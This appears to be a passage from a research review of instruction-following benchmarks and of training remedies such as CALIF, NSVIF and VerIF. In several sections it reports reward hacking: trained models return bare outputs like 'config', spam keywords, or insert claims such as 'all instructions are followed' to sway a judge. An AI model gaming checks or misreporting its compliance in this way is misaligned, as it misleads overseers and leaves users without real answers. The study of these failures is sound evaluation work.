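The third premise needs evidence. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested whether responses that satisfy IFBench's constraints also answer the request. They measured how often responses satisfied the constraints with IFBench's usual metric, prompt-level loose accuracy. To measure answer quality, they had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each response from 1 to 10, and averaged the three ratings.

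Frontier models with higher constraint scores tended to give worse answers. The researchers also ran the requests without constraints to check whether those models were just bad at the requests. All the models in this comparison got high ratings without the constraints. Adding the constraints lowered the ratings, and the largest drops were among the models with the highest constraint scores.

In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a full explanation when it received only the request, and the judges gave it 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model returned "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and the judges gave it 2.00. The response contains five numbers, so IFBench counts it as a complete success. Artificial Analysis uses only IFBench's constraint scores to measure instruction following, so its ranking wouldn't reflect the drop in the judges' score.

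Some constraints make a good answer impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. Even the best response would be a poor summary, so a low rating wouldn't be the model's fault. But an explanation can easily include five numbers, so DeepSeek V4 Pro could have met both the request and the constraint.

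### How far to trust the ratings

The judges' instructions list depth and creativity among the criteria, so a short answer may lose points even if it would satisfy the user. People also tend to prefer longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), people voted between two models' answers, and the longer one won 72 percent of the 999 decisive votes where the lengths differed. Constraints often shorten answers, which could explain part of the drop in ratings.

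Judges may also favor their own company's models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found this bias even on criteria that code can check. When a response failed such a criterion, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass the response if they had written it themselves. Using several judges, as Yoon and colleagues did for the frontier models, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

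These biases could change the order of the models or the size of the drops. But any reader can see that "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is not an explanation, and the biases can't account for that failure. So the evidence that such failures happen is stronger than the evidence for a trend across models.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* depends less on judges, because it uses math problems, factual questions and programming tasks with known answers. It takes problems that a model has already solved and adds to each prompt a constraint that the model's solution happened to satisfy, such as including a certain word. On math problems with 1 to 16 required keywords, eight models satisfied over 94 percent of the constraints on average but solved only 84 percent of the problems they had solved before.

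The constraints account for only part of this loss. As a control, the researchers reworded math problems to be as long as the prompts with constraints. Six models solved an average of 94.6 percent of the reworded problems and 89.4 percent of the problems with five constraints of various kinds. About half of the loss therefore appeared when the prompt merely became longer. In some of the other failures, the models reached the right solution but gave it in the wrong form, such as a number without its unit.

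### What happens when checkers supply the reward

A narrow test can do more harm when developers train on the same kind of constraint. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards typically favors responses that checkers score above the average for the same prompt. If the reward depends only on the constraints, leaving out the answer doesn't lower it. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a higher reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

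Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 DPO, a model with eight billion parameters, in this way:

| Test | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Familiar constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFBench | Mostly unfamiliar constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | General requests, scored by a model judge | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| GSM8K | School math | 84.3 | 83.2 |
| MMLU | Knowledge, multiple choice | 68.7 | 66.4 |
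| BBH | Mixed reasoning tasks | 68.7 | 68.9 |

The model kept most of its knowledge and math ability, but the judge rated its answers to general requests much lower. In one extreme example from the paper, the model had to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most profit, in a response of at least 972 words with several keywords and six highlighted sections. The response repeated the keywords in bold, over and over, and included no calculation.

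In *IFDECORATOR*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025) used code to detect such shortcuts. If a prompt asks for a blog title in double angle brackets, like `<<title>>`, a model can pass the check by returning the literal text `<<title>>`. The researchers wrote trap prompts that invite such shortcuts and a program to detect them in responses. A trained model took a shortcut on 14.53 percent of the trap prompts. The rate fell to 7.60 percent when training also used a model judge to check whether each response did what the user intended. The researchers kept the traps out of the reward because a model could otherwise learn to avoid only the shortcuts that the program detects.

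Yoon and colleagues measured how training affected answer quality in five setups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. On average, the constraint score on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of the answers fell from 4.51 to 2.96.

The change is also visible without a judge. Qwen3-1.7B's average response shrank from 485 tokens to 152. In one example, the model had to explain a Python function without using any word more than five times. Before training, it explained the function in three sentences and satisfied the constraint, but after training it answered "config".

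Meeting a hard constraint sometimes lowers the quality of a response, but that can't explain all of the decline in ratings. When a response failed before training and passed afterward, the rating fell by an average of 2.05 points. When it passed both times, the rating still fell by 1.26 points, even though the model had already met the constraint with a better answer.

Training on form also made some models worse at following semantic instructions. These are Tülu 3 8B's scores on ComplexBench, by type of requirement:

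| Requirement | Before training | After training with checkers alone |
|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 51.4 | 55.4 |
| Word use | 58.5 | 54.2 |
| Meaning | 60.8 | 56.4 |
| Usefulness and accuracy | 58.9 | 50.0 |

This is good evidence for the third premise, because one model got better at form and worse at everything else. The effect isn't universal, since Qwen3-4B with reasoning passed 44.6 percent of complex single-message prompts in AdvancedIF after training, up from 41.1 percent. Training with checkers alone improved 14 of the 45 scores across the five setups and three tests with semantic instructions.

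Publicly released models show a similar pattern. In each of three pairs of OLMo 3 models, the model after reinforcement learning satisfied more constraints than the one before it, but its answers were rated worse. That training also included other tasks, so the checkers may not be the only cause.

### Adding a preference reward

One remedy is to reward the answer as well as the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model, which scores responses by how much people would be expected to prefer them. If V is the reward from the checkers and S is the reward model's score, the final reward F is

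F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7

F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7

F = V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the reward model's average score. With the same V, a response that scores above the threshold gets a reward 1.5 higher than one that scores below it. A good answer that satisfies none of the constraints gets no bonus.

This restored most of the lost quality, with an AlpacaEval score of 31.6. But the IFBench score rose only to 30, compared with 44.6 for checkers alone, so most of the gain on unfamiliar constraints disappeared. Developers also have to run a second model throughout training.

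### How CALIF works

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no second model. CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, uses a frozen copy of the model from before training, which this kind of training often keeps anyway. It starts from Bayes' rule. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response has the highest product of the other two terms. The first, p(c | y, x), is the probability that the response satisfies the constraint, which a checker tests. The second, p(y | x), is the probability of the response given the request alone, which the checker does not measure. "Config" would be a very unlikely reply to someone who asked only for an explanation of a function.

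CALIF estimates the second term with the original model's average log probability per token:

ℓ(y) = (1/n) × Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here n is the number of tokens in the response, and π is the probability the original model assigns to each token, given the request and the tokens before it. The value is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean the text is more predictable.

Simply rewarding high values of ℓ encourages a different shortcut: writing repetitive text, which is easy to predict. When the researchers tried this on Qwen3-1.7B, its average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and its rating fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

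CALIF therefore rewards a range of values. Before training, the original model writes one response to the request with the constraint and one without it. Their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, mark the bottom and top of the range. If r is the share of constraints that a new response satisfies, its reward is

r if ℓ < ℓ₀

r + 0.1 if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and r > 0

0 in all other cases

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no response gets the bonus, and the reward is r up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

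Suppose a prompt asks for an explanation of a function and requires the word "config", with ℓ₀ = −1.6 and ℓ₁ = −0.9. The values of ℓ below are invented for illustration:

| Response | ℓ | Constraint | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single word "config" | −6.0 | Pass | 1 |
| A full explanation with the word | −1.2 | Pass | 1.1 |
| A full explanation without the word | −1.2 | Fail | 0 |
| One sentence with the word, repeated 50 times | −0.4 | Pass | 0 |

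The bonus is small, but training compares responses to the same prompt. If several of them pass, the extra 0.1 favors the full explanation.

### What CALIF gains and gives up

These are the averages for the five setups:

| | Constraint score on IFBench | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checkers alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF raised constraint scores by less than half as much as checkers alone did, but it preserved answer quality. Some of the gain from checkers alone came from responses like "config", so the difference between 44.93 and 34.64 overstates what a user would lose with CALIF. CALIF also improved 40 of the 45 scores on tests with semantic instructions.

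Qwen3-1.7B's rating fell to 2.16 when the researchers removed the lower limit of the range, and to 3.51 when they removed the upper limit. They also tried strengthening a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behavior, but when the penalty was strong enough to preserve the rating, the score on constraints rose only from 22.22 to 23.00.

Training with a stronger model as a judge produced slightly higher-rated answers than CALIF, but they satisfied fewer constraints. For Tülu 3 8B, the judge reward gave a rating of 5.43 and a constraint score of 26.89, compared with 5.23 and 29.78 for CALIF. The rating comparison favored the judge reward because the judge used the same instructions as the final evaluation.

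CALIF assumes that the original model answers requests well, because that model's own responses set the range. The largest model tested has eight billion parameters, and an average rating of 4.59 leaves much room for improvement.

### The case for testing form

Tests of form still have advantages. A checker costs almost nothing to run and normally returns the same result each time. When Xu and colleagues had three judges score the same responses to ComplexIF's tasks with semantic instructions, a model's score varied by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge. Form itself also matters when software has to read the response.

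Obeying simple rules is also a necessary part of following instructions. If a model keeps using commas after a user has banned them, the user has reason to doubt that it will obey a ban on discussing competitors. But a model that passes the comma test may still discuss competitors. Failure is weaker evidence when hardly anyone would set the constraint, because a model that can't alternate words with odd and even numbers of syllables may still do everything its users ask.

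Rankings on form also tend to agree with broader rankings. In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) combined IFEval with AlignEval, their test of how well models judge responses. The combined ranking of 23 models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with a ranking based on human votes on Chatbot Arena. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. The result doesn't show how closely IFEval's ranking alone would match the human one. In ComplexIF, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between 14 models' rankings on 1,245 code-checked tasks and their rankings on 1,471 tasks scored mostly by judges.

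### What a correlation of 0.92 establishes

ComplexIF's correlation shows that a test of form can separate strong models from weak ones. It is much less useful for choosing among strong models. The same seven models make up the top half of both rankings, with these percentages of tasks passed:

| Model | Code-checked tasks | Judged tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.4 | 72.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36.2 | 70.9 |
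| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.5 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 28.8 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.5 | 65.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.2 | 71.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.6 | 69.7 |

Among these seven, the correlation is only 0.43. As *RSI Arena* points out, even with ten models a correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance, and with seven it has to be higher. Correlations usually shrink when the models are closer in ability, so 0.43 doesn't show that the two skills are unrelated. But the code-checked scores would mislead someone choosing between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 27B for work that depends on tone.

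Claude Opus 4.6 leads on the judged tasks, but it also wrote those tasks and was one of the three judges, which makes the change of leader less certain. Without its own verdicts, its lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro falls from 3.6 to 2.4 points.

The overall figure of 0.92 may be too high. Code checks 2,044 of the 10,003 criteria in the judged part, so the two parts measure some of the same skills. The researchers also ran the Claude and Gemini models with reasoning on and most of the others with it off, which probably helped the same models in both parts. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5 27B would have moved from ninth place to second on the code-checked tasks.

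Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that form and meaning are one skill. Taller children tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Similarly, larger and better-trained models tend to do better at both form and meaning. But training on checkers can raise the form score alone, as it did for Tülu 3 8B. This could explain how form and meaning can correlate across many models while the frontier models that score best on IFBench give some of the worst answers.

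ComplexIF also couldn't detect a response like "No. 0 1 2 3 4,", because nobody rates whether responses in the code-checked part answer the request, and the judged part uses separate tasks.

The conclusion of the streetlight argument is therefore right if people read the score as a measure of general instruction following, but the error can go either way. The score can overstate how well a model follows instructions if the model was trained on checkers, and it can understate how well models follow ordinary requests if the test is full of difficult constraints. In ComplexIF, models satisfied 37.5 percent of the code-checked constraints and 90.6 percent of the criteria in the judged part.

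Developers can look for the first problem without a judge by running the same requests with and without the constraints and comparing the lengths of the responses. If a constraint doesn't limit length but the responses shrink from several paragraphs to a few words, someone should read them before trusting the score.

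## Can code checks and model judges be combined?

Hybrid checking sends some of a prompt's constraints to code and the rest to a model judge. MaXIFE and several tests of program code work this way. The method lets a test include instructions on tone and meaning without relying on a judge to count words.

### One prompt through the pipeline

Suppose a shop gives a model this prompt: "Reply to a customer whose parcel is late. Use at most 60 words, include the word 'refund' and sound apologetic." The model answers in 22 words: "We're so sorry that your parcel is late. It should reach you by Friday. If it doesn't, we'll refund the full price."

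Code should pass the length and the keyword, and a judge should pass the tone. But an error can enter at each step:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the prompt | A model lists three constraints | It leaves out the word limit, so nothing tests it |
| Choose a method | Length and keyword go to code, tone to a judge | Tone goes to code, which searches for "sorry" |
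| Write the checks | The code allows up to 60 words | The code requires fewer than 60, so a 60-word reply fails |
| Run the checks | The judge recognizes an apology | The judge accepts "We're sorry you feel that way" |
| Combine the verdicts | All three must pass | The scorer accepts two out of three |

The first step, turning a prompt into a checklist of constraints, seems fairly reliable. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do this in *IF-CRITIC*. They inspected its checklists for 1,000 prompts by hand and found 97.5 percent entirely correct. A mistake in a checklist would affect the evaluation of every response to that prompt, however good the later checks are.

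Turning scores into a pass or fail involves a choice as well as a risk of error. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) uses code to check format and wording, and GPT-4o-mini to check meaning and legal requirements. Each check can give partial credit, and a score of 0.5 or higher counts as a pass. A response that only half meets a constraint can therefore pass, even when code checks it.

### How NSVIF checks a response

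Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, automated the whole process. Their system, NSVIF, needs only a prompt and a response:

1. A language model lists the constraints and writes a logical formula that shows how they fit together.
2. The model labels each constraint as "logic", which code can check, or "semantic", which requires understanding the text.
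3. For each logic constraint, it writes a checker in Python. For each semantic one, it writes a short prompt for a judge.
4. The system runs all the checks. If a checker crashes, the model gets three attempts by default to repair it. If these fail, a judge decides that constraint instead.
5. Z3, a program that solves logical formulas, combines the verdicts. The system reports whether the response complies and, if not, which constraint it broke.

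For the parcel reply, the formula is simply length ∧ keyword ∧ tone, so all three must hold. The formula matters more when a constraint has a condition. "If the parcel is over a week late, offer a refund" becomes

late → refund

which is false only when the parcel is over a week late and the reply offers no refund. A scorer that listed "offer a refund" as a separate constraint would wrongly fail a reply about a parcel that is two days late.

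### NSVIF compared with plain judges

Su and colleagues also built VIFBench, a set of 820 prompts with responses, to test programs and judges that check instruction following. Each prompt has two to ten constraints, and labels show which ones the response breaks. Of the responses, 391 follow every constraint and 429 break at least one.

The researchers compared NSVIF with a plain judge, which is the same model deciding pass or fail in one step after seeing two examples. Their main measure is

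F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of passed responses that really comply, and recall is the share of compliant responses that pass. Accuracy is the share of all 820 verdicts that are right.

| Model | F1, NSVIF | F1, plain judge | Accuracy, NSVIF | Accuracy, plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8 | 69.1 | 95.0 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 94.8 | 71.6 | 95.2 | 65.6 |
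| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 93.2 | 71.2 | 93.8 | 72.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83.9 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 79.6 |
| GPT-4o | 82.0 | 66.2 | 84.4 | 54.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.3 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |

F1 overstates how well some of the plain judges did. A program that passed every response would have an F1 of 64.6, and GPT-4.1 came close to passing every response. It wrongly passed 347 of the 429 noncompliant ones.

NSVIF did badly with GPT-4o-mini, which listed the constraints correctly for 734 prompts but mislabeled at least one constraint for 508. For example, to check whether a text was about education, it wrote code that looked for the word "education". NSVIF then rejected about three-quarters of the compliant responses.

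More experiments with GPT-4.1 help to separate the benefit of code from the benefit of splitting the prompt:

| Method | Wrongly passed | Wrongly failed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 347 | 2 | 57.4 |
| Judge with an automatically improved prompt | 41 | 173 | 73.8 |
| Judge that debates in three roles | 117 | 60 | 78.4 |
| NSVIF with a judge for every constraint | 81 | 49 | 84.1 |
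| Full NSVIF | 23 | 18 | 95.0 |

Splitting the constraints and using the formula added about 6 points over the best judge that handled the whole prompt, and code added another 11. Much of the gain from code came from constraints like word counts, which GPT-4.1 tended to estimate.

VIFBench suits this method well. Every prompt has at least one constraint that code can check, and the only semantic constraints concern topic and tone, which Su and colleagues chose because they seemed the least subjective. The advantage may also be smaller with newer judges. DeepSeek-R1, the only model in the comparison built to reason at length, was the best judge without NSVIF and gained only 6.4 points in accuracy with it.

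### When a generated checker is wrong

Full NSVIF made 41 errors with GPT-4.1. In 24 of them, the model altered the response when passing it to a checker, so the checker tested a different text. Software could avoid this by giving the checker the saved response directly. Another 12 errors came from judges' verdicts on semantic constraints, and 4 from judges that took over after code failed. The remaining error occurred because the model added a constraint that wasn't in the prompt.

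The fallback to a judge helps only when code visibly fails. If a checker requires fewer than 60 words instead of at most 60, it still runs without an error message, so nothing triggers a repair. GPT-4o made a more serious mistake of this kind. It missed part of an instruction to ignore certain lines when counting words, so its checker counted the wrong text.

*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) has a model write a separate Python function for each constraint, ignoring the others. This keeps each function simple, but a function can give the wrong result if another sentence in the prompt changes what its constraint means. For example, if a prompt sets a limit of 300 words and another sentence excludes headings from the count, the same function has to handle both.

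Models write simple checkers well. For *VerIF*, Qwen2.5-72B wrote checkers for length, format and keywords, and the researchers found almost no errors when they read the code. Checkers for the written rules of software projects are harder to write, and reviewers accepted only about 87 percent of those that Claude Opus 5 wrote for SWE-CC. Running a new checker on a few responses written to pass and a few written to fail would catch many misreadings of the constraint, especially if some responses are exactly at the limit.

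### Using both kinds of check in training

VerIF uses hybrid checking as a reward. Code checks what the paper calls hard constraints, and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, judges the soft ones, such as style. Later training work such as *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) uses the same division. VerIF's reward is

reward = (code + judge) / 2

The code score is 1 if the response meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and the judge scores the soft constraints the same way. A parcel reply that has the right tone but is 70 words long would get 0.5.

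The researchers trained Tülu 3 SFT, an open model, on about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. CFBench, the last test in the table, covers a wide range of constraint types.

| Reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 |
| Code for hard constraints, judge for soft ones | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42.0 |
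| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39.0 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The full reward gave the best result on all three tests. Replacing code with the judge lowered scores by only 1 to 3 points, a difference that another training run might change. Removing the judge lowered scores much more.

Of the four rewards, code alone led to the lowest IFEval score, even though code can check everything in IFEval. The training data probably explains this, because about 78 percent of its constraints were soft and a reward from code alone did not cover them.

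Tülu 3 SFT also improved on AlpacaEval, where a judge rates answers to general requests, from 7.9 to 22.0. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained a related model with checkers alone, its AlpacaEval score fell. VerIF's judge may have protected the quality of the answers, but the two experiments also used different starting models and data, and CALIF protects quality without a judge. In VerIF's other experiment, a small DeepSeek model's AlpacaEval score fell slightly, from 16.6 to 15.5.

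The judge took about 180 seconds on eight high-end processors to score one batch of responses, roughly 80 percent of the time for each training step. A smaller judge trained on QwQ-32B's verdicts took 120 seconds on a single processor, but the model trained with it scored 80.0 on IFEval instead of 84.5.

### AdvancedIF gives everything to the judge

For *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), people wrote 1,645 prompts and up to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each one. OpenAI's o3-mini judges every criterion, even those on length and format, and a response passes only if it meets them all. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 77.9 percent.

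Human-written criteria remove most of the risk in the splitting step, because the person who wrote the prompt also decided what it required. But the judge's verdicts remain uncertain. On a separate set of responses that people had labeled, o3-mini's verdicts had an F1 of only 0.723.

The researchers also trained their own judge from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, using people's verdicts and the reasons they gave. Training raised its F1 from 0.515 to 0.728, about the same as o3-mini's. When they used this judge to train another copy of Maverick, that copy's AdvancedIF score rose from 51.4 to 58.1.

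Early in the experiments, the model learned to influence the judge by adding claims such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses. The researchers stopped this by adding two criteria to every prompt, one against self-evaluation and one against answers that break off.

One of the paper's examples shows what a code check could add to a model judge. The prompt asks for an invitation to a dragon-themed birthday party with "only 5 exclamation points". A model trained with the original Maverick as judge wrote the invitation, stated that it had used five, and then rewrote the text over and over. The paper contrasts this with a much cleaner invitation from the model trained with the improved judge, but that invitation has ten exclamation points, an error that one line of code would have caught.

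### How reliable are the judges?

Xu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B as the judges for ComplexIF. Changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was usually the most lenient and GPT-5.5 the strictest.

Each pair of judges agreed on 93 to 95 percent of the criteria that code couldn't decide. That sounds high, but about 90 percent of these criteria pass under any judge, so two judges would agree on about 85 percent by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

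κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the closest pair, agreement corrected for chance is roughly (0.945 − 0.85) / (1 − 0.85), or 0.63. The exact values for the three pairs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

ComplexIF's tasks have about five judged criteria on average, and a response has to meet them all. A judge that marks 1 or 2 percent more of the criteria as unmet can therefore lower a score by several points.

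Model rankings barely changed between judges, with correlations of at least 0.97. A judge that is strict with every model lowers all the scores without changing their order, and other disagreements partly cancel out over thousands of criteria. The scores are therefore much more useful for comparing models under the same judge than for deciding whether one particular response complied.

Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), rewriting criteria to make them clearer increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *IF-RewardBench*, compared 22 judges with human labels directly, using 842 prompts and 6,011 responses. These are some of the results for judges that checked one constraint at a time:

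| Judge | F1 on satisfied constraints | F1 on violated constraints | Rank correlation with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who hadn't made the labels | 0.923 | 0.744 | 0.755 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.909 | 0.681 | 0.609 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.887 | 0.610 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.882 | 0.496 | 0.395 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.840 | 0.251 | 0.181 |

The first column makes the judges look better than they are. The responses satisfied about three-quarters of the constraints, so a judge that passed nearly everything would score well. Detecting violations was much harder. Judges also did worse when prompts had more constraints and when stronger models wrote the responses, so a judge that is good enough for today's models may not be good enough for the next generation.

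The judges generally did better on numbers and format than on style or social situations. But in VerIF's comparison of response pairs, QwQ-32B was right 73 percent of the time on style and 29 percent on length. Newer judges may count better, and people also find style harder to judge.

When model judges disagree, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single judge. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that when four judges agreed on a criterion, they matched human labels 96.6 percent of the time. When they disagreed, the majority was right 69.5 percent of the time, while the best single judge, o3, was right 79.9 percent. Test designers could therefore accept unanimous verdicts and have a person review the disputed ones.

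### Should a code verdict override the judge?

If code measures exactly what the constraint says, a model judge should not override its result. A claim in the response such as "Total of 5 exclamation points used" may mislead a judge, but it won't affect a program that counts the marks. If people dispute a word count because of contractions or hyphens, the test's author should define "word" more clearly instead of letting a judge decide each case.

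If code measures only a proxy, such as the word "sorry" for an apologetic tone, it shouldn't override the judge.

Sometimes code can show that a response fails but not that it passes. If a prompt asks for five paragraphs on five different topics, code can reject a response with four paragraphs, but a model judge has to read a response with five to check that the topics differ.

Code can also measure part of a response and leave the verdict to a model judge. When preparing training data for IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues had a model find the relevant part of a response, such as its titles. A Python script then measured its length, and another model used the result to revise its verdict. This works for a rule like "each title must be 8 characters long" when a program can't reliably find the titles. The model no longer has to count characters, though it can still pick out the wrong text.

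Running both methods on a sample of responses is useful even when the code check determines the final result. If the judge passes many responses that the checker fails, either the judge is miscounting or the checker implements the constraint incorrectly, and a person can usually tell which by reading a few of those responses.

### Wider coverage and less repeatable scores

Code checked only about a fifth of the criteria in the judged part of ComplexIF. The results of those checks were the same under all three judges, but a test limited to code would have left out most of what the prompts asked for. That is a strong reason to use model judges as well, even with some loss of repeatability.

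Test makers can limit the loss by publishing the code-checked and judged results separately. If a single figure combines them, readers can't tell whether a model improved or the judge became more lenient. If test makers also save the responses, researchers can rescore them with a new judge when a company withdraws the original judge. Otherwise, the change of judge could affect scores more than the difference between two models does. For example, the two latest Claude Sonnet models in ComplexIF were only 1.8 points apart on the judged tasks.
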